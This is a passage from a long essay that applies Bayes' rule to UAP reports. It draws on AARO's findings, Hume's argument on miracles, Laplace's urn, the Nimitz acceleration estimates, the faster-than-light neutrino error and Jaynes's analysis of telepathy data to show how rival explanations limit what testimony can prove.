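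A third case dates from 1967, when Robert Salas, an Air Force captain, was in charge of ten nuclear missiles from an underground bunker in Montana. A guard above reported a glowing oval over the gate, and then all ten missiles went offline. AARO's investigators concluded that the Air Force had been testing a generator that imitated the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. It stood on a platform 60 feet up and glowed orange before it fired. Nobody told the crews, for fear that the Soviet Union would learn that a first strike could disable the missiles. Salas still believes that aliens intervened. On AARO's account, the witnesses were right that there was a glow and that the missiles failed, but mistaken about the cause.

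Ryan Graves, who heads the pilots' group Americans for Safe Aerospace, objects in Sentinel News' *Backlash against the Wall Street Journal* that the story does nothing to explain the sightings that pilots report almost daily. He is right that a doctored photograph in a Nevada bar cannot explain what a pilot sees. The deception mostly explains why people believe in a cover-up, and it weakens the evidence from rumours. A secret aircraft that the deception was meant to protect could still explain a sighting, but only where and when it flew.

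### Two hypotheses under one name

None of these cases involved a craft that did what the triangle is supposed to have done. The secret-technology hypothesis therefore needs to be split in two:

- Misjudged craft: a secret craft of fairly ordinary performance, which the witnesses misjudged. The triangle could have been a quiet, dark drone that was closer and slower than the agents thought.
- Breakthrough craft: a secret craft that truly performs as reported. The triangle really did go from a hover to about 1,800 miles per hour almost at once, without noise or exhaust.

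When secret aircraft have explained sightings, witnesses have almost always misjudged what they saw. Secret aircraft have sometimes exceeded what the public thought possible, as the U-2 did, but by amounts that engineers could explain. OXCART's A-12 sustained more than three times the speed of sound at 90,000 feet, so even the triangle's estimated speed is within human reach. But reaching that speed silently from a standstill just above a ridge would conflict with established physics.

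### Could a government hide technology generations ahead?

The blogger dynomight argues in *I still think it's very unlikely we're observing alien aircraft* that the breakthrough craft is extremely unlikely. Some reports describe objects that accelerate at 700 times the force of gravity with no visible wings or propulsion. dynomight does not think any government is competent enough to develop technology that uses new physics and is so many generations ahead of public knowledge, and keep it completely secret. There is no historical example. The closest is the Manhattan Project, but many scientists around the world knew at the time that an atomic bomb might be possible.

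The Manhattan Project is a good test because it had about as much money, talent and urgency as a secret project could have. It began in August 1942 and stayed secret from the public for three years. Its lead lasted only until 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. A reader of dynomight's post notes that spies had stolen the design. The builders of a breakthrough craft would have had to outdo the project by discovering the physics themselves, turning it into a working machine, and keeping both from foreign spies and the rest of science.

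Some government secrets last for decades. A commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that 10,000 people kept quiet about Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, for 30 years. Poppy, a series of American satellites that intercepted Soviet radar signals, first flew in 1962, and the US government did not declassify it until 2004. But everyone knew that governments broke codes and launched satellites. As another commenter says, only the details were hidden, and few people found those interesting. Hiding how well a known kind of machine works is much easier than hiding a new kind of physics.

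In the mid-1950s, when the CIA worried that the Soviets might have built a flying saucer, Wilton Lexow, who ran its Applied Sciences Division, asked why they were still developing conventional aircraft. Similarly, a government that today owned a silent craft capable of the triangle's reported performance would have little reason to keep spending heavily on jets and ordinary drones. It might do so as a disguise, or because it had only one working prototype, but each added assumption makes the hypothesis less probable.

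These arguments justify a very low prior for the breakthrough craft, though how low depends on the reported performance. If the agents had reported a triangle that climbed unusually fast and left a trail of hot exhaust, the history of the U-2 and the A-12 would support a much higher prior.

### If instruments confirmed what the agents saw

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the prior of 0.03 for a secret human craft is made up of 0.02999 for a misjudged craft and 0.00001 for a breakthrough craft, so that only one in 3,000 sightings of secret craft involves a breakthrough. The likelihood for the misjudged craft stays at the illustrative 0.02. The likelihood for the breakthrough craft is 0.1, the same as for aliens, because either would really have done what the agents described.

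If the agents' account is the only evidence, splitting the secret-craft hypothesis in two changes almost nothing. The misjudged craft has a probability of about 34%, as the whole hypothesis did before the split, and the breakthrough craft has a probability of about 0.06%.

Now suppose that several sound instruments had tracked the triangle and confirmed its performance. That would rule out error, a hoax and the misjudged craft, since in all three the object did not really fly that way. Leave the other illustrative likelihoods unchanged. Only three explanations remain, and their illustrative posteriors depend heavily on two small priors:

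| Explanation | Likelihood (illustrative) | Prior (illustrative) | Posterior | Prior with the two swapped (illustrative) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough craft | 0.1 | 0.00001 | about 8% | 0.0001 | about 83% |
| Unknown natural cause | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 8% | 0.001 | about 8% |
| Aliens | 0.1 | 0.0001 | about 83% | 0.00001 | about 8% |

With the first set of illustrative priors, the probability of aliens rises from 0.6% to about 83%. Swapping the priors for aliens and the breakthrough craft makes the breakthrough craft about 83% probable instead. The instrument readings can't distinguish between the two explanations because they would be the same in either case, so the Bayes factor between them is 1.

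Without splitting the hypothesis, the full illustrative 0.03 would still be assigned to secret human craft, with a likelihood of 0.02, and confirming the performance would put the probability of a secret craft at about 98% and of aliens at under 2%. Someone who says a confirmed triangle would probably be one of ours because the U-2 was is making this mistake. The U-2 makes it more probable that witnesses misjudge secret planes, but the measurement would have ruled out misjudged planes. The U-2 does little to raise the probability of a secret craft that breaks the expected limits of flight.

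The 83% for aliens is no better supported than the 98%, since it depends on an illustrative alien prior ten times as large as the one for a breakthrough craft. Someone who accepted Sandberg's estimate of one in a billion for alien visits could set the alien prior for this sighting no higher than that. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability of aliens would then be at most about 0.005%, even after the instruments had confirmed everything, and a breakthrough craft and an unknown natural cause would each have a probability of about 50%.

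### Why secrecy is weak evidence

Measurements cannot distinguish a breakthrough craft from an alien one, so people often turn to the government's behaviour. A government would black out a sighting's date to hide either its own secret craft or an alien one. Officials blacked out the month and day of the triangle sighting, which suggests to many people that they know what it was, but the redaction does little to show which of the two it was. If the chance of a redaction were, for illustration, 95% with a breakthrough craft and 90% with aliens, the 10 to 1 odds in favour of aliens in the first illustrative case would fall only to about 9.5 to 1.

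Redactions are also common when there is nothing remarkable to hide. The Debrief describes a classification guide from April 2020 that made the times and places of UAP detections secret. Under a rule like that, officials would withhold the date of a sighting whether the cause was a spaceship, a stealth drone or a balloon, because the details might reveal what military sensors can detect. The redaction therefore does little to distinguish between the five explanations.

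Official denials are often weak evidence against secret technology, because an agency with a secret aircraft would deny having one, as would an agency without. The Air Force, for example, spent years attributing U-2 flights to the weather. Knuth, Ailleris and colleagues (2025), in *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)*, read a 2021 Pentagon report to Congress as confirming that UAP are not American and are unlikely to come from any other country, which they note left open a non-human origin. Some denials do deserve more weight, since misleading Congress in a formal report is riskier than misleading a member of the public, and AARO says that it had unrestricted access to classified programmes. Even so, the Journal's reporting shows that AARO's public account was incomplete.

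International Business Times UK's *UFO Expert Mark Rodeghier Questions Air Force Secrecy* (2026) covers the latest complaints about the Air Force's past deceptions and the history of its misleading U-2 explanations. This record makes it reasonable to trust official denials less, but that only brings the Bayes factor of a denial closer to 1 and does not turn the denial into evidence for aliens.

If secrecy raises the probability of a cover-up, openness must lower it, because the probability of a hypothesis before an observation is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. A person whose suspicion grows when the government withholds files, and also when it releases them, has made a mistake.

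Insiders' rumours of an alien programme are weaker evidence than they seem, because secret human technology can lead sincere people with security clearances to believe in a programme that does not exist. In the case of Yankee Blue, hundreds of officers may have believed in such a programme because their superiors told them about it. AARO also found that people it interviewed had named real classified programmes and wrongly connected them with aliens, and that none had first-hand knowledge of those programmes.

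Documents can mislead in the same way. In November 2026 the government released a contractor's plans for an underground vault. CBS News' *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"* (2026) describes the vault as a store for "exotic material or tissue" that the company was seeking. The plans are evidence that the company hoped to obtain such things, not that anybody had them. AARO describes a similar case, KONA BLUE, a proposed Department of Homeland Security programme to study recovered alien craft. Its supporters assumed that the craft existed, the department rejected the proposal, and nobody ever collected any craft.

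Evidence would be more useful if it were much more probable under one explanation than the other. A human craft needs factories, suppliers, test flights and money, and sooner or later its makers usually crash one, sell one or put one on display. Lockheed Martin disclosed its Polecat, a tailless drone with a 90-foot wingspan, a year after its first flight. If a company unveiled a small black triangle that could perform as reported, the human explanation would become much more probable. If none appeared, its probability would fall only slowly, because some programmes stay hidden for a long time. Poppy's satellites stopped operating in 1977, 27 years before the government declassified them.

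## Why a claim that conflicts with established science needs strong evidence

The triangle would be remarkable if it flew as the agents described, and the evidence that it did is their account. Sceptics usually answer such accounts with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea is much older. The philosopher John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, quotes Peter Annet, an English critic of Christianity, who wrote in the 1740s that "a history of an extraordinary uncommon kind should have more than common proof".

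Bayes' rule gives an exact meaning to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. An extraordinary claim has a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a very large Bayes factor, which means it is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Such evidence need not be dramatic or expensive.

To bring a claim to even odds, the evidence must have a Bayes factor equal to the prior odds against the claim. Reaching a posterior probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, requires a Bayes factor 99 times as large.

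| Prior | Bayes factor needed for 50% | Bayes factor needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 billion | about 99 billion |

As an illustration, if the alien explanation has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and the agents' account has a Bayes factor of 57, that Bayes factor would have to be about 175 times larger to make the explanation as likely as not. It would have to be about 17,000 times larger to make the explanation 99% likely.

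### Hume's argument on miracles

The best-known argument for demanding such strong evidence is by the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, first published in 1748. It concerns miracles, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A wise person fits the strength of a belief to the evidence, and all evidence about things one has not observed comes from experience.
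2. Testimony is no exception. People trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and how much they should trust them depends on the number and character of the witnesses and how they tell the story.
3. A miracle violates a law of nature. Uniform experience supports those laws, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be.
4. One must therefore weigh the testimony against the experience. The stronger side wins, but the weaker side reduces its force.
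5. Testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.
6. No miracle has ever had testimony that good.

In the last step of his argument, Hume says that no miracle has had enough witnesses of unquestioned sense, education and honesty. He adds that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and that miracle stories are found mainly among "ignorant and barbarous nations". These reasons are weaker against several federal agents with no known motive to invent a triangle sighting, but the earlier steps would apply to them as much as to anyone.

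Earman calls the essay an abject failure. He takes the third step to mean that uniform experience gives a law a probability of 1 and any exception a probability of 0. On that reading, no testimony could raise the probability of an exception, and scientists could never discover that a supposed law, such as the conservation of energy, had exceptions. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, replies that Earman quotes a 1761 letter but leaves out its last clause, where Hume wrote that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one. Hume must then have meant very strong evidence by "proof", not certainty. Millican seems right, because Hume allows in the essay that enough consistent reports from every country could establish that the whole Earth had gone dark for eight days in 1600.

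Earman also thinks that the fifth step is trivial. On his reading, it amounts to the rule that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not. Millican gives it more content by treating it as a comparison of two numbers that one can estimate separately. Let m be the probability of the event before anyone reports it, and f the proportion of reports from that kind of witness that are false. Then:

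P(the event happens and the witness reports it) = m × (1 − f)

P(the event does not happen and the witness reports it) = (1 − m) × f

If an event has probability m, and a witness is wrong about whether it happened with probability f, then a report that it happened is more likely to be true than false exactly when f is smaller than m. For a report of a one-in-a-million event to be probably true, the witness therefore has to be wrong less than once in a million times.

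Millican gives the example of a medical test that is wrong once in a thousand times, for a condition that one person in a million has. Among a billion people, the test would be positive for 999 of the thousand who have the condition and for 999,999 of those who do not. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having it. Most people expect a much higher chance because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is.

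### Price's lottery and Laplace's urn

Richard Price, a minister who had published Bayes's essay after Bayes's death, attacked this argument in 1767. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), he drew on Bayes's results. Price pointed out that people often believe reports of very improbable events, and are right to. A newspaper that is accurate two times in three might print nine unusual stories, such as someone reaching the age of 100, a death by lightning, or the birth of triplets. A reader who rejected all nine because each event was rarer than a newspaper's mistake would, on average, reject six true stories. Price's more extreme example was a lottery. The chance of the tickets coming out in any given order is almost infinitely small, yet even the most ordinary report of the draw is enough to remove all doubt.

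Earman notes that Hume thanked Price warmly and called the argument "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". Hume had claimed that no testimony for a miracle can ever amount to a probability, but in the 1768 edition of his essay he claimed only that none ever has. Earman is unsure whether Price prompted the change.

In 1814 the French mathematician Laplace worked out when Price's argument holds. Suppose a box contains 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who announces the ticket drawn is wrong one time in ten. She announces number 79. In a million such draws, 79 would come up 1,000 times, and she would announce it correctly 900 times. She would also make 99,900 mistakes on the other draws, but these would be spread evenly over the 999 wrong numbers possible on each draw, so only about 100 of them would be announcements of 79. About 900 of her 1,000 announcements of 79 would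 therefore be true, which makes the report 90% reliable even though the event had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000.

With one white ball and 999 black ones in place of the tickets, the same witness reports the colour of the ball drawn and is still wrong one time in ten. In a million draws, she would correctly report 900 white balls, but she would also mistake 99,900 black balls for white. Only 900 of her 100,800 reports of a white ball would be true, or 1 in 112.

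The prior and the error rate are the same in both cases, but the probability of this particular false report differs. She announces 79 about once in 10,000 times when the ticket is another number, but reports white once in ten times when the ball is not white. Her report therefore has a Bayes factor of about 9,000 for the ticket and only 9 for the ball. If she had bet on 79 and named it whenever she gave a false answer, her announcement would also have a Bayes factor of 9, and the probability that it was true would be 1 in 112, the same as for the white ball.

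Price wrongly claimed that if a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that somebody drew the only black ball from a heap of 100, the odds are nine to one that the report is true. The other 99 balls are white, and every mistake about a white ball would be a report of a black one, so the probability that the report is true is only 1 in 12.

Millican accepts that Hume's rule, as he reads it, fails on lotteries, and he gives his own example. The horse Foinavon won the 1967 Grand National at odds of 100 to 1, after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if one radio report in twenty contained an error, listeners were right to believe this one, because an announcer who got the result wrong would have been very unlikely to make that particular mistake. Millican therefore revises the rule so that testimony can establish an event only if a false report of that event,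 from that kind of source, would be less probable than the event itself.

The agents' account has some features of each case. Like a report of a lottery number, it is detailed, which makes it less probable that they invented or imagined the whole thing. But their most likely mistakes would all make an ordinary object seem strange, just as every mistake about a black ball is a report of a white one. If they overestimated the distance to a nearby drone, it would seem large, fast and strangely silent all at once. The detail also adds little support for the alien explanation, which gives no reason to expect a matte-black triangle in particular.

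### Names and murder trials

Large Bayes factors are not rare. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling somebody his name. The prior probability that a stranger is called Mark Xu is one in a million at most, but after hearing the name, the listener would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. Hearing the name had a Bayes factor of about 20 million. A claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs a Bayes factor of about 1 million to reach 99%.

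People seldom lie about their names, and those who do have many to choose from, so someone who gives a particular name is probably telling the truth. A commenter on Xu's post adds that he would have been suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, because a joker might well pick that name, not because it is rarer. The same commenter cites the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are unlikely and claims that are fishy. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet nobody doubts a dealer who reports an ordinary jumble. Perfect order is just as likely as any other order if the pack was shuffled, but it makes people suspect that nobody shuffled it.

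Accusations of attempted murder work the same way. Hanson concludes from this comparison that the kind and amount of evidence that settles a trial should be enough to settle whether some UFOs are alien.

Suppose witnesses in some country report 1,000 real attempted murders a year and 50 that never happened. An accusation is then about 95% likely to be true, whether the country has a million people or a billion. A larger population lowers the prior probability that one particular person attacked another, but it equally lowers the chance that a false accusation will name those two people.

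Nobody can make a similar count for alien craft, because there are no confirmed cases and the number of true reports may be zero. Jurors know that murders happen and have to decide whether a particular death was one, but Hanson's minimum prior of 1 in 10,000 for aliens is partly the probability that there are any visitors to report. His comparison with murder does show that testimony counts as evidence even for events with tiny priors. Earman agrees, writing that any theory of evidence must allow for the possibility of establishing a UFO landing. He would take pieces of a flying saucer seriously, but he gives little credence to existing reports.

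Jurors also demand stronger evidence when testimony conflicts with what they know about the physical world. They would need a great deal of supporting evidence to believe a witness who swore that the killer had left through a solid wall.

### What exactly conflicts with science

Alien visitation itself would break no known law of physics. The astronomer Abraham Loeb (2022), in *"Down to Earth" Limits on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena*, notes that chemical rockets like ours reach tens of kilometres per second, about one ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, a probe could travel twice the Sun's distance from the centre of the galaxy in about half a billion years. Most stars formed more than a billion years before the Sun, so there has been enough time for such a journey. Machines that copied themselves along the way could reach some ten billion habitable planets in under a billion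 years.

Looking for alien probes in the Solar System is ordinary, if neglected, science. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dates the proposal to 1960 and treats searches of the Solar System as one branch of the field. He also quotes a 1982 petition in which Sagan and 72 other scientists argued that no argument made in advance should be "used as a substitute for an observational program". Sagan, known for the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, evidently did not think a low prior was a reason to stop looking.

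The prior for alien visitors is low because of doubts about how often intelligence arises and whether it would travel here and then hide only partly. The conflict with physics comes instead from how some of these objects are said to move.

A craft that accelerated at thousands of g in open air without exhaust, heat or a shock wave would break established physical principles or come very close. One g is the acceleration of a falling object near the ground. High acceleration alone is possible, since an artillery shell undergoes more than 10,000 g when a gun fires it. But hot gas pushes the shell, the gun recoils, and everyone nearby hears the shot. An object that speeds up has to push something else the other way, and the energy it uses has to end up somewhere, usually as heat. At supersonic speed it also has to push air aside faster than the air can flow out of the way, which creates a shock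 wave. These principles belong to the background theory, the established science that people take for granted when they set priors.

An alien origin does not remove this difficulty, since visitors who had crossed the galaxy in slow probes would still make sonic booms. To explain a silent supersonic object, a believer has to assume both that visitors are here and that they have mastered physics unknown to us. Vinding answers that we should not be confident about the abilities of a civilisation millions of years ahead of ours. That is a fair reason not to give unknown physics a probability of zero, but it is still an extra assumption that makes the alien explanation less probable. If, for illustration, only one in a hundred possible visitors could fly that way, and the agents' account depended on their doing so, the likelihood for aliens would fall from 0.1 to 0.001, and the posterior from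 0.6% to about 0.006%.

### Estimates of thousands of g

The most detailed attempt to measure such motion is by Knuth, Powell and Reali (2019), in *Estimating Flight Characteristics of Anomalous Unidentified Aerial Vehicles*. They chose a handful of cases with several professional witnesses and more than one kind of observation, such as sight, radar and infrared video. For most of them they looked for the smallest acceleration that would fit the report. If an object covers a distance r in a time t, starting and ending at rest, the gentlest way to do it is to speed up steadily for half the distance and slow down steadily for the other half. That gives:

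a = 4r / t²

The best-known case comes from November 2004, when the cruiser USS *Princeton* was on exercises off California with the aircraft carrier USS *Nimitz*. Kevin Day, a senior radar operator, told the authors that objects dropped from 28,000 feet (8,530 metres) to about sea level in 0.78 seconds. The formula gives an acceleration of about 5,700 g for that drop. After allowing for uncertainty in height and time, the authors' most probable value was 5,370 g. Each object would have reached about 46,000 miles per hour, 60 times the speed of sound.

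| Case | Basis of the estimate | Most probable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Navy transport plane, North Atlantic, 1951 | Pilots saw a disc rise from the sea, 5 to 7 miles away, in a fraction of a second | about 1,700 g |
| Japan Air Lines flight 1628, Alaska, 1986 | A radar return changed sides of the plane between sweeps 12 seconds apart | 68 to 84 g |
| *Nimitz* group, 2004: radar | Day's account of the 0.78-second drop | 5,370 g |
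| *Nimitz* group, 2004: pilots | An object vanished from sight in about a second | 150 g |
| *Nimitz* group, 2004: infrared video | The object's movement across the last 32 frames | about 76 g |

For comparison, the paper cites a missile whose airframe can withstand 50 g. It also calculates that, in the radar case, an object weighing only one tonne would have needed 1,100 gigawatts at its peak, more than ten times the output of all American nuclear power stations.

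Knuth and colleagues frame the choice much as Hume did. Either the observations are "fabricated or seriously in error", or the craft are far more advanced than any known on Earth. They favor the second explanation because of the number and quality of the witnesses and instruments, but they do not claim to have proved an extraterrestrial origin.

Their calculation does not justify that preference. For the radar case they used Bayes' rule to estimate the acceleration, and gave every value over a wide range the same prior. If that range had run from 0 to 10,000 g, 99.5% of the prior would have been on accelerations above 50 g before they considered any evidence. They also allowed for an error of about 10% in the time, but not for the possibility that the time was completely wrong. Time matters most because the formula squares it. If the drop had taken 7.8 seconds, the result would be 57 g, and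 if it had taken 78 seconds, about 0.6 g. They had no detailed radar data. Day described groups of 10 to 20 objects, so the radar may also have lost one object at altitude and picked up another near the sea, in which case no single object made the drop.

Vinding thinks the variety of evidence makes errors of this kind less likely, since the *Nimitz* case includes radar, several aircrew and infrared footage. That variety does support the view that something was there. But each source covers a different moment, and only Day's account gives an acceleration of thousands of g. The pilots' figure assumes the object disappeared because it had flown out of range, but they may have lost sight of it. The figure from the video assumes the object was 40 feet long. If it was 4 feet long and ten times closer, its acceleration was about 7.6 g.

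A video can rarely show how fast an object was moving unless the distance to it is known. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026), in *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, examined 112 military videos from the government's recent releases. To turn movement on a screen into a speed, an analyst needs the distance to the object, the speed of the aircraft carrying the camera, the angle at which the object was moving, and the camera's field of view. None of the videos comes with all four. In a 1996 clip, an object crosses the frame in a tenth of a second. It could have been a large craft a kilometre away at five times the speed of sound, or a bird close to the camera. In a 2023 clip, they used a ship of roughly known length to rule out speeds above about 0.4 times that of sound, relative to the aircraft. They also cite the Navy's "GOFAST" video, which seemed to show an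 object racing over the sea. Most of its apparent speed came from the motion of the aircraft, and the object may have been drifting with the wind.

Loeb shows how physics can help to choose between a wrong distance and an amazing craft. In 2022 astronomers in Ukraine reported dark objects 3 to 12 metres long, moving at up to 15 kilometres per second, some 10 to 12 kilometres away. The power that an object loses to the air is about:

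P = ½ × A × ρ × v³

Here A is the object's frontal area, ρ the density of the air and v the object's speed. For 10 square metres at 10 kilometres per second and an altitude of 10 kilometres, the formula gives 1.5 trillion watts. Meteors turn about a tenth of such power into light, so the objects should have been fireballs. If they were ten times closer than estimated, they were also ten times smaller and slower, which matches artillery shells, and the country was at war.

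The same formula, with the same area and air density, gives about 13 trillion watts for the *Nimitz* object at its top speed, more than ten times the power that Knuth and colleagues calculated without air resistance. If a tenth of that power became light, the object would have looked roughly as bright as the Sun from 10 kilometres away. Nobody reported a flash, which is strong evidence that no ordinary solid object made that descent. The remaining explanations are unknown physics or a mistake, and a mistake about the 0.78-second duration has a much higher prior.

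*Why supersonic UAP events are not accompanied by acoustic booms?* (2026) attributes some sightings not to craft but to hypothetical nuggets of dense matter a few thousandths of a millimetre across, each surrounded by a glow metres wide. Witnesses would mistake the glow for the object, and the tiny core would disturb too little air to cause a boom. This would be an unknown natural cause, and its prior is also low because nobody has detected such a nugget.

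Other writers who take UAP seriously are cautious about the evidence. *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* (2024) lists sudden acceleration and missing sonic booms among the properties commonly attributed to UAP, and notes the lack of openly accessible, published evidence for any of them. Knuth and colleagues maintain in their 2025 review that hard data show accelerations of hundreds to thousands of g, but add that more data are needed to rule out observational errors.

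The triangle report needs far less correction to fit known technology. Covering 1.5 miles in three seconds from a standstill, with steady acceleration, takes about 55 g. If, for example, the agents overestimated the distance fivefold and the dash took six seconds, the acceleration would be 2.7 g, which a small racing drone can manage.

### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Physicists had to make the same choice in 2011, with much better evidence. The OPERA collaboration timed neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock, travelling from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector about 730 kilometres away under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September the team announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, which made them faster than light by about one part in 40,000. The result had a significance of six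 standard deviations, meaning that random error alone would produce so large an effect only about once in a billion times.

Most physicists still expected to find a mistake, because a century of experiments supported the rule that nothing travels faster than light. The result also conflicted more directly with an observation from 1987, when neutrinos from an exploding star some 160,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA had measured, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so the comparison was not conclusive. The OPERA team had asked other scientists to look for an error.

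In early 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver was not fully plugged in. This delayed the signal by about 73 billionths of a second and made the neutrinos seem to arrive early. A second fault, in a clock, partly offset the first. After the team corrected for both faults, the neutrinos' speed was consistent with that of light, and other detectors in the same laboratory gave the same result.

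The one-in-a-billion figure covered only random error. Suppose the prior for neutrinos travelling faster than light was one in a million, and an experiment this complicated had a 1 in 100 chance of an unnoticed fault of about the right size. A fault was then 10,000 times as probable as a discovery. Collecting more data would have reduced the random error but left those odds unchanged, because the loose cable would have delayed every signal. The strong prior gave physicists good reason to keep checking the equipment. Strong priors can also mislead, as when eighteenth-century scholars wrongly dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky.

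The investigators could find the loose cable because they still had the equipment and the recordings. For the 0.78-second drop, Knuth and colleagues had an operator's recollection. If the radar had a similar fault, nobody can find it from the operator's memory.

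## How rival explanations limit what a report can prove

A radar can lose one object and pick up another, and a witness can misjudge, misremember or lie. Amazing reports therefore sometimes appear when nothing amazing has happened, and the more often they do, the less any one of them can prove.

### The 1/e limit

Let e be the probability that a report of some kind would appear if aliens had nothing to do with it. The Bayes factor for aliens is the probability of the report if aliens were responsible, divided by e. No probability is higher than 1, so the Bayes factor cannot be higher than 1/e:

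posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | aliens) / e ≤ prior odds / e

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 0.001 and the prior for aliens is 1 in 10,000. The Bayes factor is at most 1,000 and the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are at most about 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. This limit holds even if an alien craft would have been certain to lead to such a report. The next table gives the highest possible posterior for other illustrative numbers.

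| Chance of a false report, e (illustrative) | Prior 1 in 100 | Prior 1 in 10,000 | Prior 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 50% | about 1% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 91% | about 9% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 99.99% | about 99% | about 0.1% |

A report can make alien visitation more likely than not only if the probability of getting that report without alien visitation is smaller than the prior odds of visitation. This is close to Hume's rule as Millican reads it.

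Every rival explanation adds to e. The amount it adds is its probability, assuming aliens were not responsible, multiplied by its likelihood. For the triangle, the illustrative amounts total about 0.00175, so the probability of aliens was only 5.4% even with a likelihood of 1. If investigators excluded hoaxes, secret craft and unknown natural causes, error alone would keep e at the illustrative 0.001, and the probability of aliens could not rise above about 9.5%.

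Rare causes add up too. If a thousand different coincidences each had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to such a report, together they would make e 0.001. A believer could correctly call each one absurdly improbable without lowering e.

Doubts about e also count. Suppose someone is 90% sure that trained agents would give a false account of this kind only once in a million times, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they would do so once in a hundred. Their overall estimate of e should be the average, about 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Even a small chance that witnesses are much less reliable than they seem therefore limits how much their report can prove.

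Counting every incidental detail, such as the ridge and the colour, would make 1/e enormous but barely change the Bayes factor. The limit is most useful when the description is broad enough that an alien craft would usually produce a matching report. A striking detail raises the limit only if false reports seldom contain it.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (2003) works through a case with overwhelming evidence against chance in a section of *Probability Theory* called "Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers". Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five cards was the target in a British telepathy experiment. By chance, she should have been right one time in five, or 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. The experimenters reported 9,410 correct guesses, 25.8 standard deviations above that.

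Her success rate was only 25.4%, which a telepath could match by truly reading about one card in 15 and guessing the rest. But over 37,100 guesses, that score is extremely hard to attribute to luck. If chance is given a success rate of 20% and telepathy the rate observed, each correct guess multiplies the odds in favour of telepathy by 25.36/20, or about 1.27, and each wrong guess multiplies them by 74.64/80, or about 0.93. After 9,410 correct guesses and 27,690 wrong ones, the Bayes factor for telepathy is about 10^136. Even starting from Jaynes's own prior for telepathy, about 1 in 10 billion, this calculation gives telepathy a posterior probability that begins with more than 100 nines.

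Jaynes did not believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic, because the calculation allows only two explanations and he could think of perhaps 100 more that were not too far-fetched. The experimenters might have made mistakes in the records. Mrs Stewart might have amused herself by using a little mirror that nobody noticed. Someone might have left out her bad days, or made up the data. Jaynes called all of these "deception", including the innocent ones, and supposed that they could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could.

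Chance is then out of the running, and the other two explanations share the probability in proportion to their priors. If T is the prior for telepathy and D the total prior for deception:

P(telepathy | report) ≈ T / (T + D)

The table shows this step by step, using Jaynes's 1 in 10 billion for T and an illustrative 1 in 1,000 for D. It assumes that Mrs Stewart scored at a steady 25.36% and that both deception and telepathy would produce that rate.

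| Guesses so far | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 800 | about 53% | about 47% | about 1 in 21 million |
| 2,000 | about 0.004% | over 99.99% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | practically 0 | over 99.9999% | about 1 in 10 million |

The probability of telepathy rises a thousandfold in the first 2,000 guesses. By then chance is very improbable, and the last 35,000 guesses don't change the relative probability of telepathy and deception. A higher success rate would only have made chance improbable sooner. At 60%, deception would have become more probable than chance after about 18 guesses instead of about 820.

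For this reason, Jaynes wrote, advocates of telepathy who produce ever more astonishing data defeat their own purpose. He credited Laplace with seeing in 1814 that people who tell miracle stories weaken the belief they want to inspire, because the stories make it so probable that the teller is mistaken or lying. This is slightly overstated, because the probability of telepathy never falls in the table. Only the probability that the experiment was honest and free of mistakes does. Telepathy would become less probable only if a sensational score were more probable from a cheat than from a telepath, which may be true of some scores and some UFO stories.

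The same arithmetic applies to the agents' triangle. A report of a faster, stranger or more detailed triangle would be less probable if the agents were accurately describing an ordinary drone, but not necessarily if they were mistaken or had made it up.

Jaynes's test is very hard to pass. Someone whose prior for telepathy is 1 in 10 billion would have to be convinced that error and fraud were less probable than that, and no single experiment could achieve this. Researchers can get around the problem by letting doubters check for themselves. Jaynes and his student Larry Bretthorst faced similar disbelief when they found a way to get far sharper results from certain laboratory signals than the standard method allowed. Jaynes wrote that people would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once, but they did not believe the actual claim of several orders of magnitude. The two won the argument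 by giving away their computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on their own data. Witnesses who saw a triangle fly into a canyon once cannot offer doubters a similar check.

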